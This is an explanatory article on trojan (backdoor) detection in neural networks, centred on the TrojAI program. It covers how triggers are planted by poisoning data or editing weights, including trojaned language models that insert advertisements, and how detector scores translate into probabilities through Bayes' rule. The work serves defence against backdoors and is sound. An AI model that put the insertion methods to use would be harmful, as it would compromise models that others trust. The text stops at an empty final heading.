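# What a trojan detector's benchmark accuracy says about one deployed model

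## Trojan detectors and the benchmarks that score them

A trojan, often called a backdoor, is a behaviour deliberately hidden in the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a concept or a pattern in an image. A trojan detector is a program that examines a whole trained network and outputs a score for the presence of a trojan. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold. Models that score above it are flagged, and the rest pass.

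Researchers rate trojan detectors on collections of models they trained themselves, with trojans in about half, so they know the right answer for every model. Suppose a highly rated detector finds no trojan in a model that an organisation is about to deploy. The organisation first needs to know what the detector does and what the collection contains to judge how sure it can be that the model has no trojan, because the rating describes only how the detector did on that collection.

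Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the program in 2019 and started it in 2020. After it ended, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) described its methods and results. The program was meant to help a buyer who receives a finished model from a third party, often without access to the training data, and must decide whether to trust it. IARPA's public program page, *TrojAI*, states the aim as software that can detect trojans in such models before they are deployed.

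### What a trojan looks like

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with traffic signs. A network learns from labelled photographs to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. Someone with access to the training data adds a few photographs of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled "speed limit sign". The trained network then classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. It still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so a test on ordinary photographs shows nothing wrong.

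A trigger such as the yellow square has to be rare in normal use. IARPA points out that a common trigger would hurt the network's everyday performance and make its users suspicious. The trigger can still be an ordinary object. IARPA gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

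Attackers can make the trigger more selective than this. The TrojAI testers planted trojans that worked only on one class of object, only at one place in the image, or only in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, they also trained it on correctly labelled images with the trigger in the wrong setting, so that the patch alone would not set off the behaviour. Other triggers had no location, such as a photo filter that gave the entire picture a sepia tone.

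In a language model, the trigger is usually a phrase in the prompt. The TrojAI testers inserted such trojans by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). One of their trigger phrases was "mercury laboratory thermometer". It appeared so often in the fine-tuning examples that the model would supply the last two words whenever a prompt ended in "mercury", which made the trojan very easy to find. The testers then built subtler trojans. Reese and colleagues describe later models that answer the user's question correctly and, if the prompt contains the trigger phrase, go on to advertise a fictional product related to the question. These models composed advertisements that were not among their training examples.

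Attackers usually insert a trojan by poisoning the training data, but an attacker who has the finished model can also edit its weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe an editing method that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

### Weight analysis

One family of detectors never runs the suspect model. It looks for statistical traces of the trojan in the weights themselves. The version that the International Computer Science Institute built for TrojAI works like this:

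1. Collect models of the same general kind, each with a label, clean or trojaned.
2. Lay out the weights of each layer as a matrix and compute summary numbers from it: minimum, maximum, mean, median, spread, several measures of overall size, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to predict the label from these numbers.
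4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and read off the classifier's score.

A team at the University of California San Diego offers an explanation of why a trojan can leave a trace in a network's weights when its trigger pushes every input into one target class. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class. The target class's row must accept any picture that carries the trigger, so it accumulates an unusual amount of positive weight, and its total stands out from those of the other rows. The team checked for this with a standard statistical test for a single outlier. Since the totals also vary between clean networks of different designs, the team recommends setting the cut-off from a large set of labelled models.

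The neurons within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two networks with the same function can have their weights in different orders. Detectors deal with this by using statistics that ignore order or by sorting the weights first. If the model being tested is a fine-tuned copy of a known public model, the detector can also subtract the original's weights and examine only the difference, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection significantly easier.

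Weight analysis takes little compute. The pipeline above scored all the models in one malware-detection round in about ten minutes. Its performance tends to fall as models grow, and Reese and colleagues suggest two reasons. A trojan can be spread over many small changes in a big network, and a big network also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples. They urge some caution about the trend because different architectures are not strictly comparable.

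### Trigger inversion

The other main family works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector picks a possible target class and overlays the same patch on clean pictures from other classes. It computes which small change to each pixel of the patch would push the network's answers towards the target class, makes those changes, and repeats, while also trying to keep the patch small. After many rounds, it records the patch's size and the share of pictures that the patch sends to the target class. A tiny patch that works on nearly all of them is evidence that someone trained the network to respond to it. The detector repeats the search for other classes because any of them could be an attacker's target.

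That repetition is slow, and much of the work within TrojAI went into reducing it. K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, switches between classes instead of finishing them one at a time. It keeps returning to the classes whose patches are small or shrinking fast, with some randomness to avoid dropping the right class too early. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods. Speed mattered even more for object detectors, which label and locate many things in one picture. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a specialised successor from the same team, took a few hundred seconds.

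A search of this kind nearly always finds a candidate trigger. Clean networks have weak spots too, called natural trojans in the extreme case, so the detector needs a rule for telling them from planted triggers. TopoTrigger, from a team led by SRI International, measures the shape, colour and effect of each recovered patch and feeds the measurements to a classifier trained on labelled clean and trojaned models. Its accuracy rose by about 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in the number of training models. Inversion can therefore depend on a labelled collection much as weight analysis does, but at a later step.

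The search is harder for text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and these probabilities can change smoothly. The search raises the probabilities of words that cause misclassification. PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words, so it does not have to recover the exact trigger.

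Even this requires a short list of possible outputs, such as "positive" and "negative" for a classifier of film reviews. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, explain that the approach fails for large language models because these models generate text, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The detector is given neither the trigger nor the response that the trigger is supposed to produce. Their method, also called BAIT, therefore searches for the response instead of the trigger.

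BAIT relies on a side effect of how language models learn. Fine-tuning on a fixed target response makes the model associate the words of the response strongly with one another, so once the first token is in place, the model tends to produce the rest, with or without the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains how BAIT uses this. BAIT goes through the vocabulary one token at a time, places each token at the start of the answer to several ordinary prompts, and looks at how the model continues. After most tokens the continuations differ from prompt to prompt, but after the first token of a planted target, the same words follow with high probability whatever the prompt was.

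One target in the developers' tests was the sentence "Michael! He is the best!" If the method's assumption holds, a model with that trojan will tend to finish the sentence whenever an answer opens with "Michael", whatever the user asked. Probabilities estimated from a limited number of prompts are noisy, and the right continuation may not rank first, so BAIT follows several candidates at each step and drops those for which the model's predictions remain uncertain. It then produces a single number, the Q-score. In their tests, the developers flagged any model that scored above 0.9.

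### How TrojAI builds a round

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task, models and leaderboard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations and worked with partner laboratories to make the models.

According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* page, the first round's training collection held 1,000 networks of three standard designs. Each sorted invented traffic signs, pasted onto photographs of roads, into five classes with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Half had a trojan, and the trigger was always a polygon of one colour on the face of the sign. To learn what makes a trojan hard to detect, the testers varied the trigger's size (around 6 or 20 per cent of the sign's area) and the share of the target class's training images that they poisoned (around 10 or 50 per cent). Neither made a clear difference, nor did the network's design. The second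 round was more varied: NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists more than twenty network designs, between 5 and 25 classes per model, photo filters as well as polygons, and poisoning rates from 1 to 50 per cent.

The testers included a trained model in a round only if it met certain thresholds. Every model had to do its normal task well, because a network that keeps confusing two kinds of sign may have a trojan or may just be inaccurate. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary errors of this kind caused false positives throughout the program. A trojaned model also had to have a trojan that worked, which is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan produces the attacker's chosen behaviour.

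In a 2023 question-answering round, trojaned models had to achieve an F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) above 0.75 on both clean questions and triggered ones, where the attacker's answer counted as correct. In a 2024 language-model round, the threshold for normal ability was 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and every trigger in a trojaned model needed an attack success rate above 0.95. Ten of the datasets left 28,235 models unused, some because they fell below the thresholds and others because they were surplus. That is more models than the program used in all its rounds. The data record, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, describes the unused models as possibly "poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose".

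Some of the labels are also wrong. A software bug in the first round left four training models and two of the 100 test models labeled "poisoned" even though they contained no trigger.

The admitted models went into three sets. NIST published the training set, with labels, for teams to build their detectors on. It kept the test set secret and scored submissions against it. Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, and a team that keeps adjusting its detector to raise its test score may end up with one that works only on those models. In most rounds, NIST therefore withheld a holdout set as well. After the first round, several teams also met the success criteria on the holdout set, and NIST's testers concluded in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that the teams as a group had not overfitted the test set.

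Each team sent NIST its detector in a software container, and NIST ran it on the secret models with the network connection switched off. The program deliberately prevented teams from analyzing these models by hand because its goal was to develop automated tools for buyers. The score therefore measures how a fixed piece of software performs within a time limit, which was 30 minutes per model in the 2024 language-model round.

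Over the years the testers shrank the training sets to reward methods that needed fewer examples. The second round had offered 1,104 labelled models. For the 2024 language-model round, NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page lists two, both trojaned, and refers teams to a public repository for clean ones, though Reese and colleagues' overview of the datasets gives twelve. The test models still closely resembled the training models. NIST's pages for both rounds say the secret models came from "an identical generating distribution".

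The testers made 19,264 models for the rounds, roughly half of them trojaned. The models range from networks with a few small layers, for malware detection or simple games, to language models with 9 billion parameters. But the largest test set in the detection rounds, for classifying the sentiment of text, held only 504 models, and the one for the 2024 language-model round held 12.

### How the scores work

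A hypothetical test set has ten models, five trojaned and five clean, and a detector gives each model a score between 0 and 1.

| Models | Scores |
|---|---|
| Trojaned | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Clean | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags four of the five trojaned models and one of the five clean ones. The detection rate is the share of trojaned models that the detector flags, here 0.8. The miss rate is the share of trojaned models that it passes, 0.2, and the two always add up to one. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags, also 0.2 here. A different threshold gives different rates from the same scores:

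| Threshold | Detection rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold drops from the top of the scale to the bottom. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up to a detection rate of 1 before it moves right. Scores unrelated to trojans produce, on average, the diagonal.

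AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Five trojaned and five clean models form 25 pairs. The trojaned models at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore all five clean ones, which makes 15 pairs. The one at 0.60 outscores four, and the one at 0.30 outscores three. The detector therefore orders 22 of 25 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

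Cross-entropy treats the score as a stated probability p that the model is trojaned. The penalty is −ln p for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, and the cross-entropy is the average penalty over the test set, so lower is better. A detector that answers 0.5 for every model, using no information about any of them, gets −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The toy detector gets 0.42. Its worst penalties, 1.20 each, come from the trojaned model it scored 0.30 and the clean one it scored 0.70. If it had scored that trojaned model 0.01, the penalty would have been 4.6, and at exactly zero it would have been infinite. TrojAI teams soon learned to avoid such penalties by clipping their probabilities away from 0 and 1.

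AUC and cross-entropy can give very different results for the same detector. Dividing all ten scores by ten leaves the models in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.88. But the cross-entropy rises to 1.38, twice what a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time, because the detector now gives every trojaned model a probability below one in ten. TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main measure and later switched to AUC.

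Reese and colleagues list the scores of three teams in 17 rounds under the heading of trigger inversion. Here is a selection, with the size of each test set added:

| Round | Task | Test models | Team | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 144 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| August 2020 | Image classification | 144 | Indiana | 0.71 | 6.19 |
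| March 2021 | Sentiment of text | 504 | Indiana | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| January 2022 | Summarising text | 420 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | Purdue | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 238 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic | 48 | SRI | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | Purdue | 1.00 | 0.32 |

In the full list, 19 of the 30 entries have an AUC of 0.90 or more, and the lowest is 0.61. The list probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since Reese and colleagues introduce it by saying that inversion reached acceptable scores in more than half of the program's rounds. The list is also a little broader than its heading. For example, SRI's detector for game-playing agents measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in what it observes, and does not reconstruct a trigger.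 The strangest entry is Indiana University's, with a cross-entropy of 6.19. A detector that ranks models clearly better than chance can get a cross-entropy that high only by putting extreme probabilities on the wrong answer for many of them.

Weight-analysis scores also varied from round to round. The pipeline from the International Computer Science Institute reached an AUC of 0.99 on two malware rounds but 0.72 on a third. Its cross-entropy on that third round was 0.97, worse than if it had assigned every model a probability of 0.5. In the 2023 object-detection round, its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.93 for Purdue's inversion method.

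Purdue's perfect AUC on language models came from BAIT. The test set had six trojaned and six clean models, so the score means that BAIT ranked the trojaned model above the clean one in all 36 possible pairs. BAIT's developers also tested it on a larger set of 125 language models, twelve from the same TrojAI round and 113 that they fine-tuned themselves. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on this set, while five older search methods that the developers adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

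## The calculation from a benchmark score to a probability

An organisation that has scanned a model wants to know the posterior, which is the probability that the model is trojaned given the scan result. A benchmark measures how often the detector flags models that the testers already know to be trojaned or clean. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the posterior from these rates, but the calculation also requires the base rate, which no leaderboard contains. The base rate is the probability, before any scan, that a model of this kind is trojaned.

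### Bayes' rule for a flag and a pass

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 50 per cent is odds of 1, and 1 per cent is odds of 1/99. The odds after a scan are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, which is how much more probable that result is for a trojaned model than for a clean one:

posterior odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

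With a fixed threshold, a detector has one ratio for each outcome:

- likelihood ratio of a flag = detection rate / false-alarm rate
- likelihood ratio of a pass = miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of a trojan, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

On the hypothetical ten-model test set, the detector had a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 at a threshold of 0.5. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If half of all models are trojaned, a flag raises the probability that a model is trojaned from 50 to 80 per cent, and a pass lowers it to 20 per cent.

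At a base rate of 1 per cent, 100 of 10,000 models would be trojaned. The detector would flag 80 of them and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean models, so only 80 of the 2,060 flagged models, or 3.9 per cent, would be trojaned. Of the 7,940 models that pass, 20 would be trojaned, or 0.25 per cent. A model that passes is therefore 99.75 per cent likely to be clean, but it was already 99 per cent likely to be clean before the scan, and any report of the first figure should include the second.

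A detector's false-alarm rate limits how much a flag can raise the probability that a model contains a trojan. If the rate is 5 per cent, the flag ratio can't exceed 20, even if the detector catches every trojan. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a flag with a ratio of 20 gives a posterior of 17 per cent. The miss rate similarly limits how much a pass can lower the probability, because the pass ratio can't be lower than the miss rate, however few false alarms the detector raises.

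A second scan with another detector changes the odds again, but the two detectors' ratios can simply be multiplied only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Two weight-analysis detectors trained on the same labelled models probably miss some of the same trojans, in which case the second scan adds much less than the first. Reese and colleagues explain why combining detectors should work by citing Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes that also assumes independent voters. Their combinations improved performance on the test models, but the improvement held up to varying degrees on the holdout models.

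### What AUC leaves open

Both ratios require a detection rate and a false-alarm rate at a particular threshold. AUC summarises all thresholds at once, and it fixes neither ratio. Take two hypothetical detectors that can each output only "flag" or "pass":

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | infinite | 5 |
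| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.2 | 0 |
| Posterior after a flag, base rate 1% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Posterior after a pass, base rate 1% | 0.2% | 0% |

The two AUCs are equal because the AUC of a detector with two outputs, counting ties as half, is the average of its detection rate and the share of clean models it passes. A flag from detector A is conclusive, while a flag from detector B is most likely a false alarm at this base rate. Only detector B gives a conclusive pass. An organisation that knows only the AUC can't tell which of the two detectors it has.

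On a ROC curve, the likelihood ratio of a flag is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the point for the chosen threshold. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the slope of the line from that point to the top right corner. Curves with the same area beneath them (AUC) can pass through very different points, so the AUC doesn't determine either ratio.

The AUC limits how much the detection rate can vary at a given false-alarm rate, at least if a higher score is always stronger evidence of a trojan, so that the ROC curve has no dents. With an AUC of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detection rate can be anywhere from 25 to 85 per cent, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio between 0.79 (almost uninformative) and 0.16. With an AUC of 0.98 and the same false-alarm rate, the detector must catch at least 80 per cent of the trojans, so a pass has a likelihood ratio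 of 0.21 or lower.

To get one figure instead of a range, a common approximation treats the scores of clean models and of trojaned models as two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random trojaned score and a random clean one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

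Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold that 5 per cent of clean models exceed is 1.645 standard deviations above the clean centre, so the detection rate is Φ(d − 1.645). The rest follows from Bayes' rule:

| At a 5% false-alarm rate | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 1.81 | 2.90 |
| Detection rate | 57% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 11.3 | 17.9 |
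| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Posterior after a flag, base rate 50% | 92% | 95% |
| Posterior after a flag, base rate 1% | 10% | 15% |
| Posterior after a flag, base rate 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Posterior after a pass, base rate 50% | 31% | 9.9% |
| Posterior after a pass, base rate 1% | 0.46% | 0.11% |
| Posterior after a pass, base rate 0.1% | 0.046% | 0.011% |

Reese and colleagues cite a textbook convention that calls an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 "excellent". On the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 misses 43 per cent of trojans at this threshold, and a pass roughly halves the odds of a trojan. Raising the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 strengthens the evidence from a pass far more than the evidence from a flag, because the misses fall by three quarters while the false-alarm rate, which limits the evidence from a flag, stays where the user set it.

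A pass also does not show how close the score came to the threshold. In the AUC 0.90 column, a model that scores just under the threshold passes, even though that score is about 3.8 times as probable for a trojaned model as for a clean one. The likelihood ratio for a pass is an average over all scores below the threshold, including those far from it. Someone who can see the score should therefore use the likelihood ratio for that score, which is the slope of the ROC curve at the corresponding point.

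### A TrojAI detector with two answers

Reese and colleagues mostly report AUC and cross-entropy, not the rates needed for Bayes' rule. For one submission, however, these two figures are enough to calculate the rates.

The submission comes from round 12, in December 2022. The suspect models were small networks that classify PDF files as malicious or harmless, and the test set held 120 of these networks. One team tried restricting its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92. This detector had an AUC of 0.958 and a cross-entropy of 0.147, the lowest in the round.

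The reconstruction starts with the number of trojaned and clean models. About half the models in TrojAI's test sets were trojaned, and the split for this round can be checked using the sensitivity analysis in the program's final report. That analysis covers 120 detectors, each run on 120 models, for a total of 14,400 results. The breakdown by trigger size, which applies only to trojaned models, contains 7,200 results. Dividing 7,200 by the 120 detectors gives 60 trojaned models, so the other 60 were clean.

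When a detector has only two possible outputs, its AUC is the average of its detection rate and the share of clean models that pass. An AUC of 0.958 means that the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 55/60. The detector might have flagged 60 trojaned and 5 clean models, or 59 and 4, and so on down to 55 and 0.

The reported cross-entropy can be used to identify the right combination. A trojaned model with a score of 0 incurs an infinite penalty, so a single miss would have made the average infinite. Scoring software may cap the penalty, as the evaluators did in another analysis in the same report by replacing zeros with 10⁻¹². Even with that cap, one miss would add 0.23 to the average, more than the whole reported cross-entropy. The detector must have flagged all 60 trojaned models, and therefore 5 of the 60 clean ones.

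These numbers reproduce the reported average cross-entropy. At a predicted trojan probability of 0.92, each of the 60 trojaned models adds 0.083 to the total, and each of five clean models adds 2.53. The other 55 clean models, at a predicted probability of 0, add nothing. The total is 17.6, and dividing by 120 models gives 0.147.

This also explains the odd choice of 0.92. The detector flagged 65 models, of which 60 were trojaned, and 60/65 is 0.923. If a detector gives the same output to a whole group of models, cross-entropy is lowest when that output equals the share of the group that is trojaned. So 0.92 was well calibrated and very nearly the best possible single output for the flagged models.

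It is the right answer only where half of all models are trojaned. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 1 / (5/60) = 12, and 12 has to multiply whatever odds the user starts with:

| Base rate | Posterior after a flag |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |

The same detector, with the same error rates, would still print 0.92 in every row.

A pass looks perfect here because the detector missed nothing, which makes the pass ratio zero. By contrast, for an AUC of 0.958 and a false-alarm rate of 8.3 per cent, the bell-curve approximation gives a detection rate of 86 per cent and a pass ratio of about 0.16. Real scores may not be bell-shaped, so the actual rates, when available, are better than an estimate from AUC.

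The same team later submitted a version with a normal spread of scores. Its AUC of 0.992 was the highest in the round, but its cross-entropy of 0.244 was clearly worse than the two-valued detector's, so which detector was better depended on the measure. The later version correctly ordered nearly all of the 3,600 possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, while the two-valued detector left 300 tied. This makes the later version more useful for deciding which of several suspicious models to examine first.

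### Moving a score to another base rate

When a detector outputs a probability, its user can correct that probability for a different base rate without knowing the detection and false-alarm rates. Let p be the score, and let r be the base-rate odds for the model at hand divided by the base-rate odds in the benchmark. The corrected probability is

p′ = p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

This is Bayes' rule again. Dividing by the benchmark's odds takes the old base rate out of the score, and multiplying by the new odds puts the new one in. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published the correction for classifiers in general in 2002. For a benchmark with equal numbers of trojaned and clean models, r is simply the new base-rate odds:

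| Score on a half-trojaned benchmark | At a base rate of 1% | At a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

A score of 0.5 on the benchmark is no evidence either way, so it leaves the probability of a trojan at the base rate. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a score has to reach 0.99 before a trojan is as likely as not. Few detectors tuned for TrojAI's early leaderboards probably gave scores that high, because teams clipped their probabilities to avoid large penalties. Clipping is harmless on the benchmark but limits how much a flag can raise the probability of a trojan elsewhere. If a detector's highest output is 0.95, that probability cannot exceed 16 per cent at a base rate of 1 per cent, however obvious the trojan.

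The correction depends on two conditions. First, the scores must be calibrated on the benchmark, so that about 90 per cent of the models scored 0.9 there are trojaned. Second, only the proportion of trojaned models may differ outside the benchmark. Trojaned models must have the same distribution of scores in both settings, and so must clean models. If the attacker uses a kind of trojan that the detector handles badly, adjusting the base rate will not correct the score.

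Many detector outputs fail the first condition because nobody designed them as probabilities. For example, a Q-score of 0.9 from BAIT doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance of a trojan, so putting it into the formula would give a meaningless result.

A raw score can become a probability through Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores of some labelled models:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

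Here s is the raw score, and the fit chooses a and b. *TOP* (2021) presents a trojan detector for image classifiers and applies this method to models from TrojAI's first three rounds, using samples with equal numbers of trojaned and clean models. With just one model of each kind, the detector could rank models with an AUC above 0.8 in all three rounds. Getting usable probabilities, with a cross-entropy of about 0.5, took between 4 and 32 labelled models, depending on the round.

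A balanced sample builds a base rate of 50 per cent into b. Subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6, from b moves the detector to a base rate of 1 per cent, and a stays the same. The detectors in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) apply logistic regression directly to a model's weights, with one setting chosen to minimise cross-entropy on training models held out from the fit. Their probabilities also reflect the mix of trojaned and clean models in the training set, so they need a similar adjustment.

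### Why TrojAI changed its measure

In TrojAI's early rounds, when cross-entropy was the main measure, the target was 0.345, half the cross-entropy of guessing. Raising e to the power of minus the cross-entropy gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the detector assigned to the correct answer. For a detector that just met the target, this probability was about 71 per cent.

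The evaluators found that early detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Cross-entropy penalised a wrong probability of 0.999 three times as heavily as a wrong 0.9, although both lead to the same decision. Teams responded by working on their probabilities. In the September 2022 image round, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over a series of submissions, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. Reese and colleagues infer that the team had stopped working on separating trojaned from clean models and was adjusting its reported probabilities instead. They also say that cross-entropy encouraged detectors to report probabilities close to 0.5. The program eventually made AUC its primary measure so that teams would concentrate on distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones.

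That decision was reasonable for a research program. Anyone with some labelled models can recalibrate a detector afterwards, as the experiments in *TOP* suggest, but no recalibration will help a detector that can't distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. The decision serves the user of a single scan less well, because AUC describes pairs of models and the user has only one. A team that optimises AUC also has no reason to make a score of 0.9 mean a 90 per cent chance of a trojan, or to say where the threshold should go.

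Detectors with nearly perfect AUC can still differ widely in the probabilities they assign, as the August 2023 round on game-playing agents shows. Six detectors from one team and five from another did well enough to enter the evaluators' analysis, and both groups had an average AUC of 0.999. The first group's average cross-entropy was 0.448 and the second's was 0.128, so the typical probability assigned to the truth was about 64 per cent in the first group and 88 per cent in the second. Detectors in the first group would therefore leave a buyer who took their outputs at face value much less sure whether a model had a trojan.

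Indiana University's entry for August 2020, with an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, went wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the detector gave only answers close to 0 or 1, on a test set that was half trojaned. An AUC of 0.71 would then mean that it was wrong about 29 per cent of the models. For the cross-entropy to average 6.19 across all models, it would have to average about 21 on the wrong answers, which corresponds to odds of roughly two billion to one against the correct answer.

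The illustration also supports the change of measure. If false alarms and misses were equally common, replacing "almost 1" with 0.71 and "almost 0" with 0.29 would cut the cross-entropy to 0.60 without any new information about the models. The detector's flag would have had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which is weak evidence of a trojan, but a user who believed the original output would have been almost certain there was one.

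*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* calls cross-entropy "strictly more difficult" than AUC because it requires calibration as well as separation. That describes the measures fairly, but a detector with the better cross-entropy does not necessarily separate models better. In round 12, the two submissions ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. In their analysis of what makes trojans hard to detect, Reese and colleagues normally included only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85. A short table of detection and false-alarm rates at a stated threshold would be more useful to a buyer than either measure.

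### Error rates from small test sets

The calculation so far has used the measured rates as if they were the true ones. With few test models, the two can differ widely. In the April 2024 language-model round, four teams reached an AUC of 1.00 on six trojaned and six clean models.

That result is good evidence that the detectors find something. There are 924 ways to choose six models out of twelve, so a detector whose scores had nothing to do with trojans would put all six trojaned models on top only once in 924 tries. It is much weaker evidence that the error rates are low. Suppose a detector with a threshold fixed in advance makes no errors on n clean models. If its true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for f gives the highest false-alarm rate that the record still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

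| Clean models tested, no false alarms | False-alarm rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 252 | 1.2% |

The same table applies to misses, with trojaned models in place of clean ones. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent requires testing 299 clean models without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. The largest TrojAI test set for detection held 504 models, about half of them clean, so even a flawless result on it would not have established a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. That set was for the March 2021 round, and Reese and colleagues mention that some of the supposedly clean models in that round were poisoned.

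Assuming the worst about both rates at once would be too harsh, because a detector with a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 39 per cent would classify all twelve language models correctly only once in 400 tries. If both rates were 22 per cent, it would do so once in 20 tries, so a perfect score on twelve models does not rule out those rates. The likelihood ratio would then be a modest 3.5 for a flag and 0.28 for a pass.

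For a decision about one model, a single estimate is often easier to use than a bound. Laplace's rule of succession gives one by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success to each record, which amounts to treating every possible error rate as equally likely before the test. Six correct answers out of six become 7/8, so the estimated detection rate is 87.5 per cent and the false-alarm rate 12.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 7 for a flag and 1/7 for a pass, where the raw record gave infinity and zero. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the probability that the model has a trojan is 6.6 per cent after a flag and 0.14 per cent after a pass.

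The rule changes the ratios less for the two-valued detector from round 12, because there were ten times as many models. The ratio for a flag drops from 12 to about 10, and the ratio for a pass rises from zero to about 0.018. A pass is still strong evidence that a model is clean, but it is no longer proof. The detector's result in the round probably overstates its accuracy a little, because it had the lowest cross-entropy of at least 120 submissions, and the best of many results on one test set is usually due partly to luck.

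There are two more reasons to be cautious about the language-model result. An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold separates the trojaned models from the clean ones, but finding that threshold requires the labels. The bounds above assume no mistakes on the twelve models, and a threshold chosen beforehand might have made some. The bounds also assume that the test models are independent draws. TrojAI's language models were all fine-tuned from existing ones, and copies of one source model tend to have similar weights, so six clean copies may provide less evidence about the false-alarm rate than six unrelated models would. All of these bounds apply only to models like those in the test set. On models with less reliable trojans, the four detectors with perfect scores did worse, and one was hardly better than guessing.

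## Four views of what a clean scan is worth

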